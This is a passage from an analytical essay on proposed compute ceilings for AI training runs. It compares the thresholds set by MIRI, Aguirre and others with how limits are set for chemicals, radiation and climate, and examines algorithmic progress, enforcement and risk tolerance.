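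Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the same number in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and explained it much more fully. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

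In a separate post on the thresholds, MIRI explains why "scaling laws", the usual forecasting method, can't show where to set a ceiling. These equations use training compute to estimate how well a language model will predict the next piece of a text. To derive a ceiling from them, someone would have to know how good those predictions must be before the model can, say, automate AI research. The equations also hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. Carbon budgets similarly connect emissions to temperature but not to harm, though climate scientists can at least say a good deal about the harm at each temperature.

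MIRI's team set the ceiling below the training compute of existing models, which they believe are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Neither was quite at the frontier, and the ceiling is about a quarter of the first figure and a fifth of the second. Toxicologists also set limits below a level that has done no visible harm, but their divisor of 100 is much larger.

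The team set the ceiling below the compute used for models it considers safe, mainly out of caution, because nobody knows how much compute is too much. Existing models may also be close to having dangerous abilities, since AI companies say they can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological weapons. A secondary reason is that the agreement would take a year or two to take effect, and better algorithms would make a 10^24 model more capable by then. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10^24 run would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, so the delay alone could eliminate the whole margin.

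MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. That is sound advice if the driver knows there is a cliff, but someone who doubts that more compute leads to catastrophe at all would say the comparison assumes the main point in dispute.

MIRI had a more practical reason for the lower figure, 10^22 FLOP, which it set high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross it by accident. The agreement would also let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 in about a week, so their owner could, with no inspector present, start a run that requires approval. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find a cluster that small.

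One reader of the post suggested that superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a little over a day. No government could enforce a ceiling that low, so the reader concluded that any plan should avoid depending on one. Even if the guess is far too pessimistic, it shows that a ceiling low enough to be safe can be too low to enforce.

### 10^25: a number already in use

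*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which include a ceiling. It lists 10^25 FLOP as the strict limit proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). But the 2025 paper mentions that figure as an example of the initial ceilings that regulatory proposals "often cite", and says that crossing it would trigger higher scrutiny, which is weaker than a ban. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the 2026 listing may show what the 2025 paper was meant to propose.

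The same passage gives 10^20 operations per second as an example of a speed limit for a computing cluster. Biden's order had used that number for data centres, and the EU uses 10^25 as its trigger. Al Ramiah and colleagues list building on existing policy discussions as an advantage of compute thresholds. Their 10^25 is therefore a round focal figure, much as 2°C is in Jaeger and Jaeger's defence of it.

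Their more original suggestion is to adjust the ceiling using a broad set of ability tests. If a new model matched an older one with a third of the compute, for example, an expert panel could cut the ceiling from 10^25 to about 3 × 10^24. They say these tests are still imprecise enough to require a substantial safety margin, but not how large it should be. They reject tests of dangerous abilities as the main threshold, because a test can't detect a danger that nobody has thought of.

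### 10^27: above every existing model

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has argued for both a low ceiling and a high one. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) left the exact limit open but proposed stopping at about the level of the time, 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre admitted that nobody knows how far AI can advance before people lose control of it. He argued for stopping there because the race between companies would only become harder to interrupt.

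In a 2025 revision, Aguirre proposed a legal cap "starting at" 10^27. A footnote says only that this is more than any AI system had yet used, and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a larger or smaller number. He added a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. A cluster working at that speed would take

10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds

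or nearly four months, to reach the training cap.

Much of the gap between Aguirre's ceiling and MIRI's comes from their different purposes. Aguirre wants the cap as a backstop against superintelligence, and would deal with human-level AI mainly through strict legal liability and safety rules that depend on what a model can do. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool that is unlikely to stop dangerous human-level AI unless the limit is quite low. MIRI's team wants to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research, so it needs a lower ceiling even if it agrees with Aguirre about the danger.

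The two ceilings may also count compute differently. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany Aguirre's revised essay, add the compute of any larger model that helped to train a smaller one to the smaller model's total, so a company could not get under the cap by training a huge model and then copying its abilities into a small one. The appendixes also let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can offer something like a proof of safety. In both the essay and the appendixes, Aguirre's threshold of 10^25 brings only a duty to report or register, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as the start of licensing.

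Miotti's proposed ceiling rose too. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and colleagues published in its current form in 2025, sets a ban above 10^27 FLOP and licensing from 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey. That ceiling is a thousand times higher than the one in the 2023 treaty, and it would allow a model of GPT-4's size under licence. The survey gives no reason for the number. Better algorithms made each FLOP more powerful in those two years, which on its own would have justified lower ceilings. Both Miotti and Aguirre raised theirs, which suggests that the size of existing models influenced them more than any new estimate of the danger.

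A compute ceiling set above every model yet built adds a margin to past experience, whereas toxicologists set limits a margin below the doses that showed no harm. The closest precedent is the German council's tolerable window of 1995, which took the warmest climate in the recent geological record and added half a degree. The council could point out that plants and animals had survived close to its limit, but nobody had any experience of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

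### A ceiling that rises on a schedule

One proposal from 2023 fixes a rate of growth in place of a single number. It takes the 2°C target explicitly as its model, on the grounds that a shared figure had helped governments and other organisations to work together. The largest training run would grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. That is 58% a year, or a factor of ten every five years:

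ceiling in year Y = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP

The ceiling starts at 10^24, roughly where the trend in large training runs stood in 2022, and reaches 10^25 in 2027 and 10^27 in 2037. The proposal fixes 2022 as the start date because, if the count began on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser ceiling could gain by delaying the talks. Under this schedule, OpenAI could not have released GPT-4 until 2029.

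The proposal deliberately gives no justification for 0.2, so that people with different worries can all support it. It also names no means of enforcement, so it is a target rather than a limit. The choice of 0.2 rests entirely on the focal-point argument, which has the same weakness here as it had for 2°C, since 0.1 or 0.3 would have served as well. The 2°C target at least had the German council's calculation behind it when European ministers adopted it.

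The ceiling may not even rise in practice. When a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result, the proposal multiplies the official count for models that use it by the same factor. If methods improve threefold a year and officials count all of that improvement, the number of operations a company may actually perform changes each year by a factor of

1.58 / 3 = 0.53

so it falls by almost half. Another proposal would raise the ceiling slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in AI's abilities when a pause ends, and would let a board of experts lower it quickly after a discovery.

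### The ceilings beside the training runs of 2026

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the compute used in the largest training runs was roughly tripling each year. At that rate, the largest run would reach roughly 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. This projection could be several times too high or too low, but it is close enough to compare with proposed ceilings that differ from one another by a factor of a thousand.

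The table also shows how long 10,000 H100 chips would take to reach each ceiling at full speed. Real training runs might take twice as long.

| Proposal | Ceiling, FLOP | Share of the projected largest run | Time for 10,000 H100s | Older practice it most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 1/1,400 | 28 hours | Margin below an observed level |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 1/1,400 | 28 hours | Margin below an observed level |
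| Rising ceiling, value for 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1/220 | 7 days | Round focal figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 1/140 | 12 days | Round focal figure |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 7/10 | 3 years | Margin above an observed level |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 7/10 | 3 years | Margin above an observed level |

A cluster of 10,000 chips is a useful reference point because it is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. It draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that at 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hidden site just below the detectable size could therefore exceed a ceiling of 10^24 in little more than a day, but would need over three years to exceed one of 10^27.

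A regulator who cared mainly about enforcement would choose a number near the top of the range, much as the EPA set its limit for PFOA at the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure reliably. Aguirre, MIRI, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do not base their numbers on ease of enforcement. MIRI noted that making runs easy for inspectors to detect favours a higher ceiling, but gave that consideration little weight.

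MIRI estimates that a training run at the 10^24 ceiling costs around $1 million. At the same price per operation, a run at the 10^27 ceiling would cost about $1 billion. The lower ceiling would constrain thousands of companies and universities, while the higher one would constrain only a few very rich developers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Delay affects the proposals differently. Adopting a ceiling of 10^24 now would ban new training runs a thousandth the size of the projected largest one. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 was above the training compute of every existing model when he proposed it, but if the projection is roughly right, the largest developers have reached it in less than two years.

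## Which practices carry over to a compute ceiling

None of these proposals derives its ceiling from a stated level of acceptable risk, although aviation and nuclear regulators often start from one. The older practices for setting limits could still help, but each needs some input, such as a tested dose or a range of estimates, and for compute several of those inputs are missing or consist only of opinion.

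### Starting from acceptable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies and regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that decision to help set working limits. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

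For AI, the next step would be to trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and find the abilities at which the risk becomes too large. Those abilities become the working limits, because testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues did not extend the chain to compute. They wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

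A compute ceiling does decide that, so anyone who derives one from acceptable risk has to add a further link, from abilities to FLOP, and accept the error it brings. The main argument for doing so is that developers can calculate a model's compute before they train it, as Heim points out, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit abilities, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

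A compute ceiling also lacks an established level of acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues report that most regulators seem to have copied their levels from other industries or countries. Some looked at risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Many now use one in a million a year for the risk to an individual. They agree much less about disasters. The chance they accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

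*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reported that, in early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 20% on this point. That developer's safety framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not state the maximum risk of such harm the company would accept. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still list as unsolved how to tie such criteria to actual harm.

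### An invented example

Suppose a panel of experts estimates how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. (These numbers are invented, and no such panel exists.) In powers of ten, their combined estimate follows a bell curve. The median is 10^27 FLOP, and there is a 10% chance that danger begins below 10^25. On a bell curve the 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so one standard deviation is 2 / 1.28, or about 1.56 powers of ten. A ceiling z standard deviations below the median is

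ceiling = 10^(27 − 1.56 × z) FLOP

| Chance that danger begins above the ceiling | z | Ceiling, FLOP | Median divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10^27 | 1 |
| 67% | 0.44 | 10^26.3 | 5 |
| 83% | 0.95 | 10^25.5 | 31 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 10^25 | 100 |

A toxicologist who divided the median by the traditional 100 would also arrive at 10^25, but the hundredfold factor provides 90% safety here only because of the spread chosen for the example. If the experts agreed more closely and put the 10th percentile at 10^26, the same factor would give a 99.5% chance of staying below the danger point. If they put it at 10^23, the chance would be 74%.

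### Dividing an observed level by a factor

Toxicologists apply their factor to a dose they have tested, but the example applies it to a guess about where danger begins. The closest AI equivalent of a NOAEL is the largest training run that has caused no catastrophe. If that is the largest run projected for 2026, about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, dividing by 100 gives a ceiling of about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Little of the original justification for the factor of 100 applies to a compute ceiling. Lehman and Fitzhugh's factor allowed for differences between animals and people and between one person and another, and later toxicologists could check it against experiments. No comparable set of cases shows how far below a harmless training run a ceiling should be. The factor could still allow for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a factor of 100 covers a little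 over four years of progress.

The starting point also moves, because the largest harmless training run keeps growing, whereas a NOAEL stays the same until someone does a better study. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable and frontier models rose four- to fivefold a year, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At that pace, a regulator who recalculated the ceiling every year would raise it at least fourfold each time, while better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a similar "boiling frog" problem when companies judge a new model only by the risk it adds beyond that of recent models.

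Even for chemicals, a fixed factor protects people very unevenly. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of more than 600 chemicals. By its cautious estimates, the risk at most of the reference doses was between one in 1,000 and one in 100. The full range ran from below one in 10,000 to 62%, though the effects also differed in severity.

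The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, contains a loose counterpart to the uncertainty factor. It requires companies that sign it to include a "safety margin" when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that fail to reveal what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. These are sensible reasons for a margin, as Lehman and Fitzhugh's were, but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be.

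### The cautious end of a range

In the invented example, the rule behind the planetary boundaries would give a ceiling of 10^25 if the zone of uncertainty ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Its reasoning applies to compute with little change. If exceeding a threshold could do irreversible damage, it makes sense to stop before the range where the threshold might lie.

A range for compute is hard to set because it has to come from forecasts, which can differ enormously, whereas Rockström and colleagues could take theirs for carbon dioxide from the history of ice sheets. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a central estimate of 10^36.5 FLOP for training artificial general intelligence, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. These figures come from a 2020 study based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The cautious end, 10^33 FLOP, is a million times the highest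 ceiling in the recent proposals. The two sets of numbers don't strictly conflict, because danger could begin long before general intelligence, but a regulator who asked a different panel could get a very different "cautious" ceiling.

### Stating the odds

A table of compute ceilings could list the chance that each one is low enough and let governments choose among them, as carbon budgets do for warming limits. A negotiator who wanted 10^26 would then have to admit that, on the experts' own estimates, this ceiling had only a 74% chance of being low enough.

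In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, Chiu and Slob (2015) ask officials for the same three choices as the WHO's method for chemicals: size of effect, share of people affected and confidence. Size of effect and confidence make sense for AI, but share of people affected does not carry over easily. A chemical can harm one person in 1,000 and leave the rest unharmed. If a compute ceiling is too high, every company that trains a model up to it may produce a dangerous one, and a single catastrophe could affect everyone.

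The uncertainty is also much larger in the invented example. Its 90% confidence interval spans a roughly 140,000-fold range, compared with 40- to 60-fold for the safe dose in Chiu and Slob's examples. The interval reflects only what the experts believe, so if they all share the same mistake, the chance that it contains the true value could be far from 90%.

With a stated probability, it becomes possible to work back from acceptable risk to a ceiling. Let q be the chance that training beyond the danger point leads to a catastrophe. Then

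allowed chance that the ceiling is too high = acceptable risk / q

The table applies this to the experts' curve.

| Acceptable risk of catastrophe | Ceiling if q is 100% | Ceiling if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^23.4 | 10^25 |
| One in 10,000 | 10^21.2 | 10^22.2 |
| One in a million | 10^19.6 | 10^20.3 |

With q at 10%, the 90% ceiling of 10^25 accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe, which no aviation or nuclear regulator would tolerate. But accepting only a one-in-a-million chance leads to a ceiling that a single H100 chip could reach in between half a day and two and a half days, and no government could enforce that. The ceilings for the smallest risks also depend on the far tail of a bell curve, where nobody has any reason to trust the curve. Using this calculation to set a ceiling would be a mistake, but the calculation shows that the choice of acceptable risk can matter as much as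 the experts' estimates.

### A duty to stay lower

The literal equivalent of ALARA would be a duty to train each model with as little compute as its purpose requires.

That version loses most of the original reasoning. A single price per person-rem works only if risk is proportional to dose. On the experts' curve, halving a run of 10^25 FLOP lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to 7%, while halving a run of 10^23 FLOP lowers it from about 0.5% to 0.3%. The smaller run's risk falls nearly eight times as much per operation removed, so no single price per operation would work. A developer could also comply by inventing a better algorithm, which would produce an equally capable and dangerous model with fewer operations.

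The duty makes more sense if it applies to risk. Many industries use two risk thresholds, according to Koessler and colleagues. Nobody may go ahead above the upper one, whatever the benefit. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, as under British law. For AI, the upper threshold could be the compute ceiling, and a developer below it would have to add safeguards, such as better security against theft of the model, as long as they were worth their cost. Meeting the limit would still not be enough. But the old complaint about ALARA, that nobody knows when to stop, would apply even more strongly to AI, which has no counterpart to the NRC's $5,200 per person-rem. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty.

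### Graded duties below the ceiling

Duties that begin at stated levels, like the training and monitoring rules for radiation workers, need only a measurable quantity. Compute is measurable, and the cost of a run rises with it, so a low trigger spares hobbyists and the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar use of compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats a threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny.

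Three of the four proposals with a ceiling in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey also have a lower, regulated tier that begins at exactly a hundredth of the ceiling. The proposals express their thresholds in powers of ten, so the shared ratio probably reflects a preference for round numbers more than any calculation.

Scher and colleagues would require a developer in the lower tier to report its code, data and planned compute before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could allow only training methods from an approved list. The agreement's technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

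Officials would also learn from this tier's reports how much ability developers were getting from a given amount of compute, which they would need to know to revise the ceiling. Radiation monitoring has been useful in a similar way, because workers' dosimeter records later became evidence about cancer. Graded duties carry over to compute better than the other practices, though they can't establish where the ceiling should be.

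### Scheduled revision

The ICRP revised its limits when it learned more about a risk that had been there all along. With compute, the danger point itself moves as algorithms improve, which makes regular revision even more important. If progress lowers the experts' whole curve threefold a year and nobody changes the ceiling of 10^25, its chance of being low enough falls as follows:

| Years without revision | Chance that danger begins above 10^25 |
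|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 52% |

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the chance after four years is still only 60%.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its trigger of 10^25 operations to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim objects to changing it for hardware. A more efficient chip makes each operation cheaper, but it doesn't change what a model trained with a given number of operations can do. Cheaper operations would therefore make a compute ceiling harder to enforce, but no less safe.

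Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change the ceiling immediately in an emergency. Ordinary progress, at threefold a year, lowers the danger point by less than a tenth in a month, so this power would matter mainly after a sudden discovery. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council of governments approved it, and either the United States or China could veto approval, which would restore the old, higher ceiling. American drinking-water law, by contrast, forbids the EPA to weaken a valid limit. A similar rule for compute would keep the lower ceiling until both governments agreed to raise it, though governments might then be more reluctant to grant the emergency power.

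### Separating the estimate from the choice

In the invented example, if regulators followed the National Research Council's 1983 advice, experts would supply the curve and elected governments would choose the row. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers cannot make that choice and that companies should not make it for themselves. It reports that no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and calls for public deliberation like the expert process that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate.

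Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement has a technical body and a political council, but the technical body would recommend a ceiling, which already includes a judgement about acceptable risk. The agreement would separate estimating risk from making that judgement more cleanly if the technical body published a table of odds and let the council choose the ceiling. The EU's Code of Practice separates the two even less, because each company estimates its own model's risks, defines the tiers and explains why the result is acceptable.

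*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an alternative in which developers estimate the risk and regulators compare it with a level they fixed in advance. Fixing the level first makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever a company has built is safe enough. But Koessler and colleagues point out that it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest splitting a scenario into steps and having different outsiders estimate each one. For a biological attack, one group might assess whether a model helps someone think of a weapon, and another whether it helps them obtain the materials.

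The 1983 advice assumed that scientists would have evidence to base their estimates on. The principle remains sound for compute, but when the estimates are mostly judgement, the people who make them have nearly as much influence over the ceiling as the people who choose it.

### A round number

The focal-point argument for 2°C works about as well for 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over what vaguer language means. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Governments have also agreed to caps below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

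Rounding matters more for compute than for temperature, because neighbouring powers of ten are far apart. If governments chose 83% odds, the ceiling would be 10^25.5. Rounding it down to 10^25 would improve the odds to 90%, and rounding it up to 10^26 would worsen them to 74%.

A familiar number is also most useful when it seldom changes, but a compute ceiling has to keep falling. Negotiators could accommodate both by agreeing to start at a power of ten and cut the ceiling tenfold every two years, so that each new ceiling is also a power of ten. That rate is about 3.2-fold a year, close to MIRI's figure for algorithmic progress. The schedule would need adjusting if progress sped up or slowed down.

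### Whether procedures transfer better than numbers

A regulator setting a compute ceiling can borrow procedures from the older fields but almost no numbers. The factor of 100 for chemicals came from comparisons between animals and people, and the 50 mSv radiation limit came from fears of genetic damage. Numbers were rarely reused even among the older fields, and a factor of 100 would be absurd for carbon dioxide. Some procedures, however, were common to more than one field. Toxicologists and climate scientists both learned to state the odds behind a limit, and radiation and climate bodies both revise their estimates as evidence comes in. A procedure can also correct a bad first number, as when the ICRP cut its limit for workers in 1990.

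The argument's weak point is that those corrections depended on people noticing harm. The ICRP could count cancers, and EFSA had new mouse studies when it cut its limit for bisphenol A. If the first unmistakable sign of a dangerous model is a catastrophe, an annual review may find nothing to correct until it is too late. Smaller incidents and tests of dangerous abilities could give some warning, but regulators would have to act on them without proof of serious harm.

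Procedures can also be slow. The United States took fourteen years to adopt the ICRP's 1977 system, while in the invented example an unrevised ceiling loses its whole margin in a little over four years. A crude number can be used immediately. The inventors of the hundredfold factor said it was partly a guess, and it was in use for almost thirty years before Dourson and Stara tested it broadly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly describes limits on large training runs as an imprecise way to reduce risk that may still make the world somewhat safer when the stakes are high. It also accepts that some large runs may eventually be safe, if their developers can make a strong enough case.

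According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, the nuclear and aviation industries require designs to withstand specific accidents regardless of their estimated odds, then assess everything else probabilistically. A compute ceiling could be the fixed requirement in such a system, with risk estimates and graded duties governing what developers do below it. But nuclear engineers can use known physics and past failures to choose which accidents to design for. The people who set the first compute ceiling would have to rely largely on expert opinion, and the procedures could only improve the ceiling afterwards.

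## Where the precedents break down for compute

Regulators had decades to improve their limits on radiation and chemicals, and the hazards did not change in that time. A sievert did the same damage in 1990 as in 1977, although the ICRP had roughly quadrupled its estimate of that damage. Toxicologists could also treat dose as a fair measure of harm, correct their mistakes when animals fell sick, and use the biological similarity of rats and people to justify a safety factor. There were enough exposures for an average risk to be meaningful. Each of these advantages is weak or missing for compute.

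### A unit that grows stronger

A ceiling limits the number of operations, but its purpose is to limit what a model can do. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a run at the ceiling becomes ten times as productive after

t = 1 / log₁₀(g) years

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as is usually assumed, it grows tenfold in 2.1 years. A permitted run of 10^24 FLOP can then do what once took 10^25. For radiation, this would be like the ICRP keeping its limit for workers at 20 mSv a year while that dose came to do as much damage as 200 mSv does now.

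The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives that study's result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. It also cites a 3.2-fold estimate based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

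Estimates from more recent models are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The required compute fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the author combined the levels. A similar comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a median of about tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

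| Yearly gain | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^25 | Time until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3 years | 4 years |
| 3× (the usual assumption) | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 60× (MIRI's higher figure) | 7 months | 8 months |

The last column matters because Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings. They point out that as methods improve, inspectors can safely ignore only smaller and smaller clusters, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous.

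The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. MIRI's figures include post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or reason. The data are also sparse. Epoch AI gives the example of two models with similar scores that came out about a month apart, the later one trained with a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that difference would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

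A regulator can lower the ceiling on a schedule, but setting that schedule requires an estimate of how fast a given amount of compute becomes more productive. If officials assume a threefold gain each year and the actual gain is tenfold, permitted runs will be about 11 times as productive as intended after two years.

### Whether a ceiling would slow the progress

A more hopeful reply is that a ceiling would slow the progress that undermines it, because researchers need compute to invent better methods. Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The paper lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the compute used in the original experiments. Two possible limits for each research group were the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, and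 eight H100 chips. Either limit alone would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

Those caps are much stricter than a ceiling on single training runs. They cover everything a group computes in a given period, whereas a developer under a 10^24 FLOP ceiling could run any number of smaller experiments. The study probably understates how much compute the research used, since publications leave out most failed attempts. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The compute behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, it will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so tight caps could slow progress more in the future than they would have in the past.

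Counting innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much each innovation mattered. They trained small models with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

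Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, the group attributes 88% of the efficiency gain since 2012, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at larger scales. The group concludes that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic improvement. The innovations that help equally at every scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, it would take about 26 years for training under a fixed ceiling to achieve what once required ten times as much compute.

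That would make a stable ceiling plausible again, but only if nobody makes another advance as important as the Transformer. Barnett estimates that the experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That is 1/25,000 of a 10^24 FLOP ceiling, and one H100 at full speed could do it in half a day. A strict ceiling might keep researchers from seeing how valuable such an advance is at large scale, but it would not prevent them from making it. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated very far from tiny models, and they did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of the recent progress.

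Scher and colleagues would therefore supplement the ceiling with a ban on research into more efficient general-purpose AI. Their agreement would use interviews and whistleblowers to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do this research. Radiation limits needed no such ban, because advances in physics don't change what a sievert measures. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that these controls would also become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

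### What training compute leaves out

The sievert weights radiation so that equal doses carry roughly equal risk, but a count of FLOP has no equivalent weighting. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need to reach the same ability. The most efficient developer could therefore need only 10^24 FLOP to match what the least efficient achieves with about 6 × 10^25.

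Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Cohere's summary for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), points out that more compute does not always make a model more capable, and that a more capable model is not always more dangerous, because danger also depends on its data, its safeguards and how people use it. The summary contrasts compute thresholds with the medical threshold for low birth weight, which has a clear and direct connection to harm.

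Cohere builds AI models, so it has an interest in the argument. One of the argument's examples is that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because parameters measure a model's size, not the compute used to train it, and developers can use a lot of compute to train a small model on more data. Hooker was criticising thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny, and a ceiling needs an even closer link between compute and danger.

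Later developments have further weakened the link between compute and ability. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, brought a sudden jump in ability and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. It cannot isolate the cause, because developers changed several things within a few months.

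One of those changes was to use more inference compute, the operations a model performs when it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests with illustrative numbers that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Neither the EU's trigger nor the revoked American one counted inference compute.

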